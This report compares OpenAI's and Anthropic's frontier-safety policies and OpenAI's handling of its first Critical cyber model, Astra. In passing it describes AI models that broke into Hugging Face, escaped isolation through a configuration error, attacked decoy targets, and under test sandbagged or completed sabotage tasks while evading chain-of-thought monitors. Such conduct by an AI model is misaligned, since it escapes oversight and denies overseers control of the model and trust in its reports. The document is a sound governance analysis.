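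The changelog calls the old method, rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model, "flawed," with good reason. A model trained to refuse will do badly on a test of weapons knowledge, but its score reveals little about what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI had promised to look for the "worst known case" in both rounds of testing, which might have caught some of these attacks. But a second round of questions could not measure safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring users or selling only to trusted customers. Stein-Perlman, who criticized much of the new version in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agreed that the old approach to misuse was "deeply confused" and that the new one had fixed the problem.

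Under the new method, OpenAI lists the plausible ways a release could lead to severe harm and chooses safeguards against each. It then decides how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform. The results go into a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group.

However, the framework does not specify the required levels of performance. The 2023 definition of "medium" showed roughly how much dangerous help a released model was allowed to give. The 2025 version has only the words "sufficiently minimize," which Stein-Perlman thought could describe the right standard for any dangerous capability. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presented the change as "stronger requirements" for what sufficient protection means. The new requirements are more detailed, but outsiders would find it harder to show that OpenAI had broken them.

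*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) reaches a harsher conclusion, partly because OpenAI's chief executive can decide alone to release a model. Both the 2023 and 2025 frameworks give the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate, who can act without the Safety Advisory Group, and both let the board reverse that decision.

The 2025 framework is clearly stronger on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The 2023 framework had a single sentence on the subject, which applied only at the critical level. The 2025 version requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses a model with High cyber capability internally on a large scale. Stein-Perlman considered this "much better," but objected that OpenAI seemed willing to accept good behavior in tests as evidence of alignment. A model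 trying to get past its safeguards could behave well during testing and take a catastrophic action later.

### Which dangers the framework tracks

In 2023 OpenAI described its categories as the smallest set of "tripwires" needed to catch any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. In 2025 it adopted five criteria that a capability must meet for OpenAI to track it: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new," and "instantaneous or irremediable." Dangerous capabilities that don't meet all five can go on a list of research categories, which OpenAI studies but does not necessarily test before each release.

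Because OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable, it could exclude a danger from its firmest commitments when nobody yet knows how to test for it, even if the danger is serious. Collman and colleagues made a similar objection when Anthropic left persuasive AI out of its commitments.

OpenAI removed persuasion as a risk category in the 2025 framework. Under the 2023 framework, a model was rated medium if its content was about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece. A high rating meant the persuasive power of a "country-wide change agent," which OpenAI said could dramatically affect elections. A model rated high could not be released until safeguards lowered its score, and the 2025 framework has no equivalent limit. Axios reported that recent models had already reached medium, one level below high.

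OpenAI says that persuasion does "not fit the criteria for inclusion," but doesn't specify which of the five criteria persuasion fails. It argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In the meantime, it relies on its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI."

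Critics disputed both the judgment and its timing. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that it was a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other institutes, said the decision ignored people especially vulnerable to persuasion, such as children and those under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies would drop risks from their frameworks just as models came close to posing them.

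An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, thought it was reasonable to remove the persuasion category because persuasion is vaguer than a weapons attack and hard to test before release. Stein-Perlman also agreed with the removal, though he remained somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. The old category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), and OpenAI now includes both in its descriptions of research categories.

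OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory", gives no capability levels for it, and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. OpenAI said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

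OpenAI divided the autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement became a tracked category. Long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) and autonomous replication and adaptation (the ability to survive, spread and resist shutdown) became research categories. OpenAI said it did not fully track these two because its understanding of how they could cause severe harm was not yet mature enough.

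The 2025 framework requires much less of OpenAI if a model can replicate itself. The 2023 framework rated a model critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, and OpenAI had to reduce the risk before developing the model further. For such a capability, the 2025 version suggests making replication a tracked category. OpenAI would then still have to write the thresholds and decide what they require.

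Nuclear and radiological threats also became a research category. OpenAI reasoned that the necessary expertise is classified and that bomb makers face large physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material. Two other research categories, sandbagging (performing differently on safety tests than in real use) and undermining safeguards, cover dangers that the 2023 framework barely addressed. If OpenAI finds that a model can sandbag, it may use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability instead of the test score.

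### Whether the thresholds rose or fell

A higher threshold is a weaker commitment, because a model must be able to do more before the protections apply. In this table, "rose" means OpenAI loosened the threshold, and "fell" means OpenAI tightened it. The 2023 entries for self-improvement come from the old autonomy category.

| Threshold | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Helps an expert develop a novel threat, or helps people with basic training create any threat | Helps people with a basic technical background create known threats | Rose for help to experts; about the same for novices |
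| Biology, Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, helps anyone create a known one, or completes the engineering or synthesis without people | The same, without the part about helping anyone | Rose |
| Cybersecurity, High | Finds high-value flaws in hardened targets and shows how to exploit them, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed strategy | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Cannot be compared |
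| Cybersecurity, Critical | Develops working exploits for "all software projects," or devises and executes new attack strategies | Develops them for "many hardened real-world critical systems," or does the same with strategies | Fell |
| Self-improvement, High | Does open-ended, novel machine-learning work on real production code | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Cannot be compared |
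| Self-improvement, Critical | Does AI research fully autonomously | Is a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast for several months | Rose |

Both changes in biology follow from new general definitions in the changelog. High now covers capabilities that make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical covers those that open new ones. Helping an untrained person make a known weapon makes an existing route easier, so it no longer counts as Critical. However, a model that helps an expert create a novel but fairly weak pathogen, and is of little use to novices, now meets neither definition. In 2023 OpenAI included this case under High because it considered a weak novel threat a "leading indicator" of catastrophic ones.

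The 2025 text adds the fixed 2021 baseline for novices but doesn't specify how many novices must benefit. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the wording could mean 0.01 percent of them or all of them.

The High threshold for cybersecurity became lower in one respect and higher in another. The 2025 definition refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, which are presumably easier to attack than the "hardened" targets in the 2023 definition. But a model could meet the 2023 definition by demonstrating that a flaw was exploitable, whereas the corresponding part of the 2025 definition refers to automating both discovery and exploitation. Stein-Perlman found the new threshold vague and worried about its emphasis on automation, since a model might make human hackers far more effective before it could replace them. The 2023 framework's Medium level had covered a model that more than doubled a hacker's speed,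 although reaching that level did not restrict release.

The new definition of the Critical level covers more models than the old one. Any model that met the old standard of being able to break into all software would also meet the new standard of being able to break into many hardened systems, but the reverse isn't true. OpenAI used the new standard when it designated Astra as its first Critical model in September 2026.

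Between 2023 and 2025, the definition of High self-improvement changed from a task that a single test could check to the model's effect on an entire company. The 2025 table of safeguards lists only security controls for High self-improvement, although the framework's general rule on minimizing risk before release still applies.

The Critical threshold for self-improvement is much higher than it was in 2023, when OpenAI's example was a model that found and confirmed, by itself, a way to train AI with half the computing power. An AI researcher of ordinary human ability might manage that, but the new definition requires either a "superhuman" one or a large, sustained acceleration in AI progress. OpenAI measures the acceleration in generations of models, such as the step from o1 to o3, and gives four weeks per generation as an example of the required speed. The pace must last "several months".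 If that means three, OpenAI would have produced about three generations before the model met that part of the definition, so OpenAI labels the acceleration a "lagging indicator" and the superhuman researcher a "leading" one.

### If a rival releases first

The 2025 framework added a marginal-risk rule (section 4.3), which lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after it confirms that a rival has released a less protected system. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

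OpenAI disclosed this addition. Item 11 of the changelog mentions other systems on the market and the possibility of another company releasing a dangerous one. The item doesn't spell out that OpenAI might then require less of itself, but the announcement does: "we may adjust our requirements."

Goldman and Kahn reported a LinkedIn message in which Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, wrote that this sentence foreshadowed a race to the bottom. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told them that such a race was already speeding up. Stein-Perlman, by contrast, called the section "good." He did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but he thought a promise to announce any reduction was better than none. He also thought the section might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

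The conditions are real limits, but for most of them OpenAI itself decides whether they are met. Having stronger safeguards than the least careful company may also require very little. If a rival offered a dangerous model with no safeguards, OpenAI could meet this condition with weak safeguards, and the main protection would be its own judgment about overall risk.

Competitors' releases can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke Section 4.3. OpenAI instructs its Safety Advisory Group to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments," including how well other companies have protected comparable models, when judging whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce publicly that this affected the result. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore lead OpenAI to accept more risk from its own model without formally lowering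 a requirement.

### What the changelog left out

The changelog lists several changes that reduced OpenAI's obligations, including removing persuasion, moving nuclear threats to the research categories and choosing to "deprioritize safety drills," which OpenAI had planned to hold at least once a year. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared the two versions commitment by commitment and found 42 material changes, ten of which neither the changelog nor the announcement identified. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, used an AI model for the first round of classification, and no one else independently checked the results. But anyone can confirm the two best-documented omissions by reading the texts.

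One of them is footnote 6, in the section on which models OpenAI must test. It covers models that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning an existing model, distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it) or quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run). If the original did not cross a High threshold, these versions "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change."

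This is a sensible way to save effort on a quantized copy, which is rarely more capable than the original. Fine-tuning, however, can add abilities, and OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere in the framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. The exception for significant increases should cover such cases, but only if someone suspects the increase before the full tests are run. Decisions about which models need testing had already drawn criticism. In the week of the revision, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, and Bogen told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse.

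OpenAI also replaced its 2023 promise to test versions of new models fine-tuned for misuse with a broader promise to approximate what an attacker could achieve. It now gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it plans to release. Weights are the numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can retrain it. In the changelog, OpenAI says only that it provides "more detail" on its methods. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments," though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI had never followed the fine-tuning part of the old promise.

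According to Zhu, OpenAI's account also doesn't mention that the company weakened its commitment to outside access. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to enable external research and government access" to its model releases so that others could test them more deeply. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI works with outside evaluators only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible." OpenAI no longer promises access for every release, though outsiders did not necessarily receive less access in practice.

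The changelog also omits at least one change that strengthened the framework, the new safeguards for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability. It does not mention that OpenAI dropped its promise to have independent third parties audit its test results. The new version allows outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion and requires regular outside audits only of security. Stein-Perlman called the replacement "weaker but more honest" and said that OpenAI had ignored the original audit promise.

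## OpenAI: the first model to reach the Critical threshold

In August 2026, sixteen months after publishing its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to apply the Critical level for the first time, to an unreleased model called Astra, because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

OpenAI was already dealing with a security breach. In July, AI agents running one of its hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems.

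On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company needed a broader approach and would therefore revise the Preparedness Framework.

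On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and, in the same post, judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after the first warning.

### The definition and the evidence

A model can meet the Critical cyber threshold either by developing "zero-day" exploits (working attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack. The table compares the definition with OpenAI's plain-language summary and the evidence in its September 1 post.

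| Framework definition | OpenAI's summary | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Develops working zero-day exploits | Finds unknown flaws and develops ways to exploit them | Working exploits for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system |
| "of all severity levels" | Not mentioned | No breakdown by severity |
| In "many hardened real-world critical systems" | "many well-protected systems" | One hardened browser, one hardened operating system and tests on a browser component |
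| "without human intervention" | "without a person guiding each step" | Expert-led assessments, with no account of how much the experts helped |
| Or: devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Not mentioned | No separate result |

The summary is looser than the definition because it would also include a model that needed a person's help with a few steps. OpenAI reproduced the two formal conditions in the same post, so readers could see the difference.

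The evidence came from automated tests and experts. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model rated High, and also found two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI said it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers.

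These results are strong evidence that Astra can develop zero-day exploits, but OpenAI had to infer from a small number of difficult targets that it can do so in "many" critical systems. The inference is reasonable, and if it was wrong, the Critical label put Astra under stricter rules than necessary.

### What the framework required

The halt that OpenAI's framework requires at Critical lasts only until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard." OpenAI could write these specifications before building any of the safeguards or controls. But another rule requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, even if it never plans to release the model.

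Critical has no release test of its own. OpenAI applies the same one as for a High model.

The framework does not define the Critical standard. Its six-page appendix describes safeguards and security controls for High models, including identity checks on users, multi-factor authentication for staff and independent security audits. For Critical models, OpenAI wrote only that they call for "extreme caution" and that its approach must withstand both malicious people and misaligned models.

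OpenAI seems to have intended to fill this gap. In 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. It did not promise to do so, and the update did not happen in time. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1, it linked to the April 2025 version.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is no more specific about how much protection is enough. It uses almost the same words for its top cyber tier, allowing continued development if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels," with "appropriate safety margins."

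### What OpenAI did before the release

OpenAI slowed Astra's development but did not stop all of it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. But the framework uses the word "halt." Read strictly, it required OpenAI to stop all further development of Astra until it had specified the Critical standard.

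OpenAI could reply that it had not yet designated Astra as Critical on August 7, or that the stricter security requirements it adopted that day were the specification. The first reply is weakened by OpenAI's earlier decisions to treat models as over a threshold when it could not rule out the capability. The second is more plausible, but nobody outside the company can check it, because the framework doesn't define what an adequate specification would contain.

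OpenAI began requiring stronger isolation for any work that runs a model's own code, and separated riskier work from the internet so that a single failure would not let a model get out. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold on August 18 because OpenAI had not yet moved them to the new environments. It moved safety and alignment work first.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

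The new system checks a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated reviewers. After a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. On August 7 it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models.

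Other safeguards applied to the released model. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring were left to catch the requests Astra did not refuse. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its access program for defensive security work.

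OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the kind of behavior that had led to the July breach. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed decoy targets nearby to see whether they would attack the decoys instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

Monitoring was the weakest point. On release day, OpenAI acknowledged in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, and Astra had more control over what it wrote there. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

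The 2025 framework suggests that if a High or Critical model is found to be able to undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards should be "robust to the discovered capability." In its summary of the release, OpenAI relies mainly on evidence that Astra is unlikely to try to undermine them. Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI saw no sign that it hid complex reasoning inside ordinary text. Stein-Perlman had distrusted this kind of evidence in 2025.

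### Predicting the release from the text

On August 7, someone who had read only the 2025 framework could have correctly predicted that OpenAI would restrict work on Astra, add safeguards against both misuse and misalignment, and publish some information about them, and that it might then release the model. They would probably also have expected OpenAI to halt work completely and issue a new version of the framework, but it did neither.

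A reader of the framework could not have predicted whether or when OpenAI would release Astra. The text was consistent with a release after 27 days, a release after a year, or a decision never to release. If Astra had refused 70 percent of the harmful requests in the jailbreak tests instead of 91.5 percent, it would have been unclear from the framework whether releasing it was a violation.

OpenAI may have had such a limit internally, since it must set a required level of performance for each safeguard. But in its September 1 post, it published results without the scores it had required. Stein-Perlman had this gap in mind when he wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework "isn't much of a commitment."

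According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind these decisions, in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

### The promised revision

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework, so there are no new thresholds or consequences to compare with the 2025 text. OpenAI's *Safety*, the list of safety posts on its website, includes no revision between October 7 and November 9.

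The company has indicated what a revision might contain. In August it said that the new framework would bring its safeguards together across training and release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on their most advanced models. The company hoped that this documentation would eventually amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It was still working on a framework for these practices.

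Requiring separate documentation for every large training run would trigger scrutiny earlier. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI mostly reports on capabilities and safeguards before a release, and the strict rules on development begin only when a model reaches Critical or OpenAI forecasts that it will. With the documentation requirement, a model that OpenAI had underestimated, like the one in the July breach, would still face some scrutiny.

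On November 18 OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. As EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model now goes through three stages: research, use by employees and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains models in isolated environments without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. Staff can also order a halt, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds.

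OpenAI also disclosed a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, in training and testing its most capable models. It stopped because its monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. The model's isolation had failed less than three weeks after Astra's release. OpenAI said it had also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

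The November account is more concrete than anything in the 2025 framework about Critical models. But OpenAI published it as a description of its practice, not as part of the framework, which OpenAI can change only after a review by its Safety Advisory Group. The missing standard also affects more models now. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity.

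### Whether the threshold worked

There is a good case that the threshold worked. OpenAI warned the public before it was certain of the result, and on the same day it paused some work on Astra and widened its monitoring. It also restricted the most dangerous functions and accepted delays and a large computing bill. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

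It is harder to establish how much of this the threshold caused. In its September account, OpenAI linked the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face breach, and the second pause also followed a security failure. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," and in its August post it gave both the breach and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's August 7 measures and the limits it placed on Astra's release are most clearly due to the threshold. The breach alone might have led to much of the rest.

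The objection is that OpenAI decided what the Critical threshold required after it had the model. It defined its new security requirements in the weeks around the first warning, while it was already working to meet them, and then decided for itself that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. Even if the requirements were demanding, a company under pressure to release a model could have set easier ones and still complied with the same text.

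Some vagueness was sensible in 2025, when nobody knew what a Critical model would be like. In the appendix for High models, OpenAI suggested that it might deal with some risks from a misaligned model simply by isolating the model and limiting its permissions. After the July breach, OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models. A detailed Critical standard written in 2025 might have relied on the same mistaken assumption.

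That defense does not apply to August 2026. To judge Astra's safeguards sufficient, OpenAI needed some idea of what safeguards a Critical model required. It could have published those requirements as the missing standard before the release, even if it expected to revise them. Outsiders could then have compared the results for Astra, and for the Critical models that followed, with the standard.

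## Anthropic: what follows when a threshold is crossed

OpenAI reached its Critical threshold before it had specified what protection a Critical model needs. Anthropic's first policy had similar gaps, but the company promised to fill them in advance and to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. It has since withdrawn both promises. The current policy commits Anthropic to maintaining its existing safeguards and publishing much more about its models' risks. It explicitly requires a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors.

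### The 2023 commitment to pause

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. If a model in training set off the warning tests for the next safety level, and the security measures for that level were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the danger.

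Anthropic's next step depended on the findings. If the tests had been too cautious, Anthropic would write better ones, update the policy and continue. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put the security measures for it in place. If the model had already passed it, staff would lock down the weights at once and executives would decide whether to delete them.

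Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any model that needed ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic stated only one case in which competition would be an excuse, an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would have to consult governments before invoking this exception. A footnote added that dangerous models from other companies would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to be dangerous.

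Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government proposal, described the policy as one the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

### Exceptions added in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, gave Anthropic more ways to comply. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) could approve "interim measures" that were faster or simpler to implement. Anthropic's examples included blocking some of the model's answers, switching to a weaker model for certain subjects, and storing the weights on an isolated network.

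Interim measures had to provide "the same level of assurance" as the full safeguards, so on paper allowing them did not lower the standard. If they could not, the consequences were in one respect harsher than in 2023. Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if theft was the danger, delete its weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until the security was in place. But the two people who could approve interim measures also judged whether they were good enough, and Anthropic expected to rarely need the harsher steps.

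A footnote in version 2.0 made a larger change. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own models would then add little risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The changelog doesn't mention this footnote, the interim measures, or the removal of the promise about finances, which Anthropic replaced with a statement that it would "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses.

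In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance and instead promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It argued that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. In the same revision, Anthropic described capabilities that would require more than ASL-3 protection but did not specify the stronger safeguards.

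Anthropic stated this change in the policy's changelog but mentioned only the new promise on its web page of updates. After the release of Claude Opus 4 that May, a freelance journalist wrote in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises. The journalist later added that Anthropic had discussed the change in a redline linked from the web page.

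Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which covers theft of a model's weights. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. On May 22, Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the first time, for Claude Opus 4.

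Anthropic reasoned that theft by insiders contributed little to the dangers ASL-3 addresses. Its biological threat model involved many people using an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. For automated AI research, the main concern was sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require theft.

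This argument about likelihood is reasonable but incomplete, because one employee who stole and published the weights would give everyone an unguarded copy. Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it first had to meet it, but the timing does not show whether the company could have met the old version.

### Version 3.0: plans and recommendations

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. For each capability threshold, the new version lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and separately what it thinks the entire industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic promises to promote the industry-wide measures but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

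| Capability | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0: Anthropic's plan | Version 3.0: recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protection against misuse and theft | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protection | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
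| Helps expert teams make new and far more destructive ones | ASL-4 protection expected, with details to follow | Protection at least as strong as ASL-3, for a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups; security at about RAND's level 4 |
| Could sabotage important work, such as the safety testing of later models | No separate threshold | Describe the capabilities, monitoring and risk in public reports | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
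| Dramatically speeds up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case on misalignment | Security research, central records of AI development, alignment tests and externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering users, company insiders and the AI systems themselves; security at about RAND's level 4 |

RAND's level 4, on a five-level scale, is meant to stop even state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights.

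Version 3.0 loosened the requirements in the second and fourth rows. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to specify stronger safeguards before training or deploying a model at those levels, and its original promise not to proceed without adequate protection still applied. Under version 3.0, it can proceed with the measures in its own plan. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary published by the research organization GovAI, pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. As they described it, Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and lower them if rivals did not match them, but now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

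Anthropic replaced the old commitment with two kinds of publication. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal was to find jailbreaks more effectively than all the outside participants in its reward program for reporting them. The goals are not "hard commitments," but Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to weaken goals just because it has missed them.

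Anthropic must produce a Risk Report, which assesses overall risk and benefit, every three to six months. The reports cover its public models and any internal models that pose significantly more risk, and the company must use them to disclose noteworthy changes to its safeguards. If it starts using a riskier model internally between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognizing this. Williams and Freund knew of no other leading AI company that gave structured explanations of its decisions to proceed.

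The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to obtain an external review, but only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically speed up AI research, and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewer receives a nearly complete copy of the report and publishes an assessment, normally within 30 days. Reviewers cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they are free to criticize the company. No model met the conditions in February 2026, but Anthropic was already running trial reviews.

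### When Anthropic must still delay

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains the commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them, which apply only to highly capable models, can require a delay. Suppose Anthropic has such a model and two serious competitors, but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Must it delay? | Reason |
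|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that neither will soon have a highly capable model | Yes | Anthropic is in the lead |
| Strong evidence that both will soon have one and both can show that the risk is contained | Yes | Anthropic must first match their overall protection |
| Both will soon have one, but only one can show that the risk is contained | No | All such competitors must be able to show it |
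| Both will soon have one, and neither can show that the risk is contained | No | Neither commitment applies |
| The evidence is unclear | No | Both commitments require clear or strong evidence |

When Anthropic is in the lead, the required delay can end before the safeguards are ready. If Anthropic had a six-month lead and needed twelve months to build adequate safeguards, the required delay would end after about six months, when the lead disappeared.

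A model that could help experts design a new pathogen, but could not greatly accelerate AI research, would trigger neither commitment. The third commitment in Appendix A is broader. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily have to delay anything.

These rules require Anthropic to wait when it has little competition or when all its close competitors are careful, but not when one close competitor is careless, which is the case where Anthropic thinks waiting would do harm. Williams and Freund also found it unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to carry out even its own plan.

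### Revisions since February 2026

Version 3.1, in April, added that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances. In the current wording, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where Appendix A does not apply. Anthropic called this a clarification, and the sentence does not oblige it to do anything.

Version 3.2, later that month, strengthened the trust's oversight. The trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report whether or not the two conditions hold. It must also approve the choice of reviewer, whereas previously Anthropic only had to consult it. Anthropic must brief the trust regularly on new models, test results and safeguards. However, the trust can choose a private review, so the public may not see the result.

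Version 3.4, the current July version, tightened one reporting rule and loosened another. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in a public report, at least in general terms. But it now has to show the full text to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. It cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Version 3.0 had relied on employees who could read the full report to object if the public version hid something important, and fewer employees may now be able to do that.

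### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic's central argument was that AI safety is a collective-action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If one developer paused development to build safeguards while the rest continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

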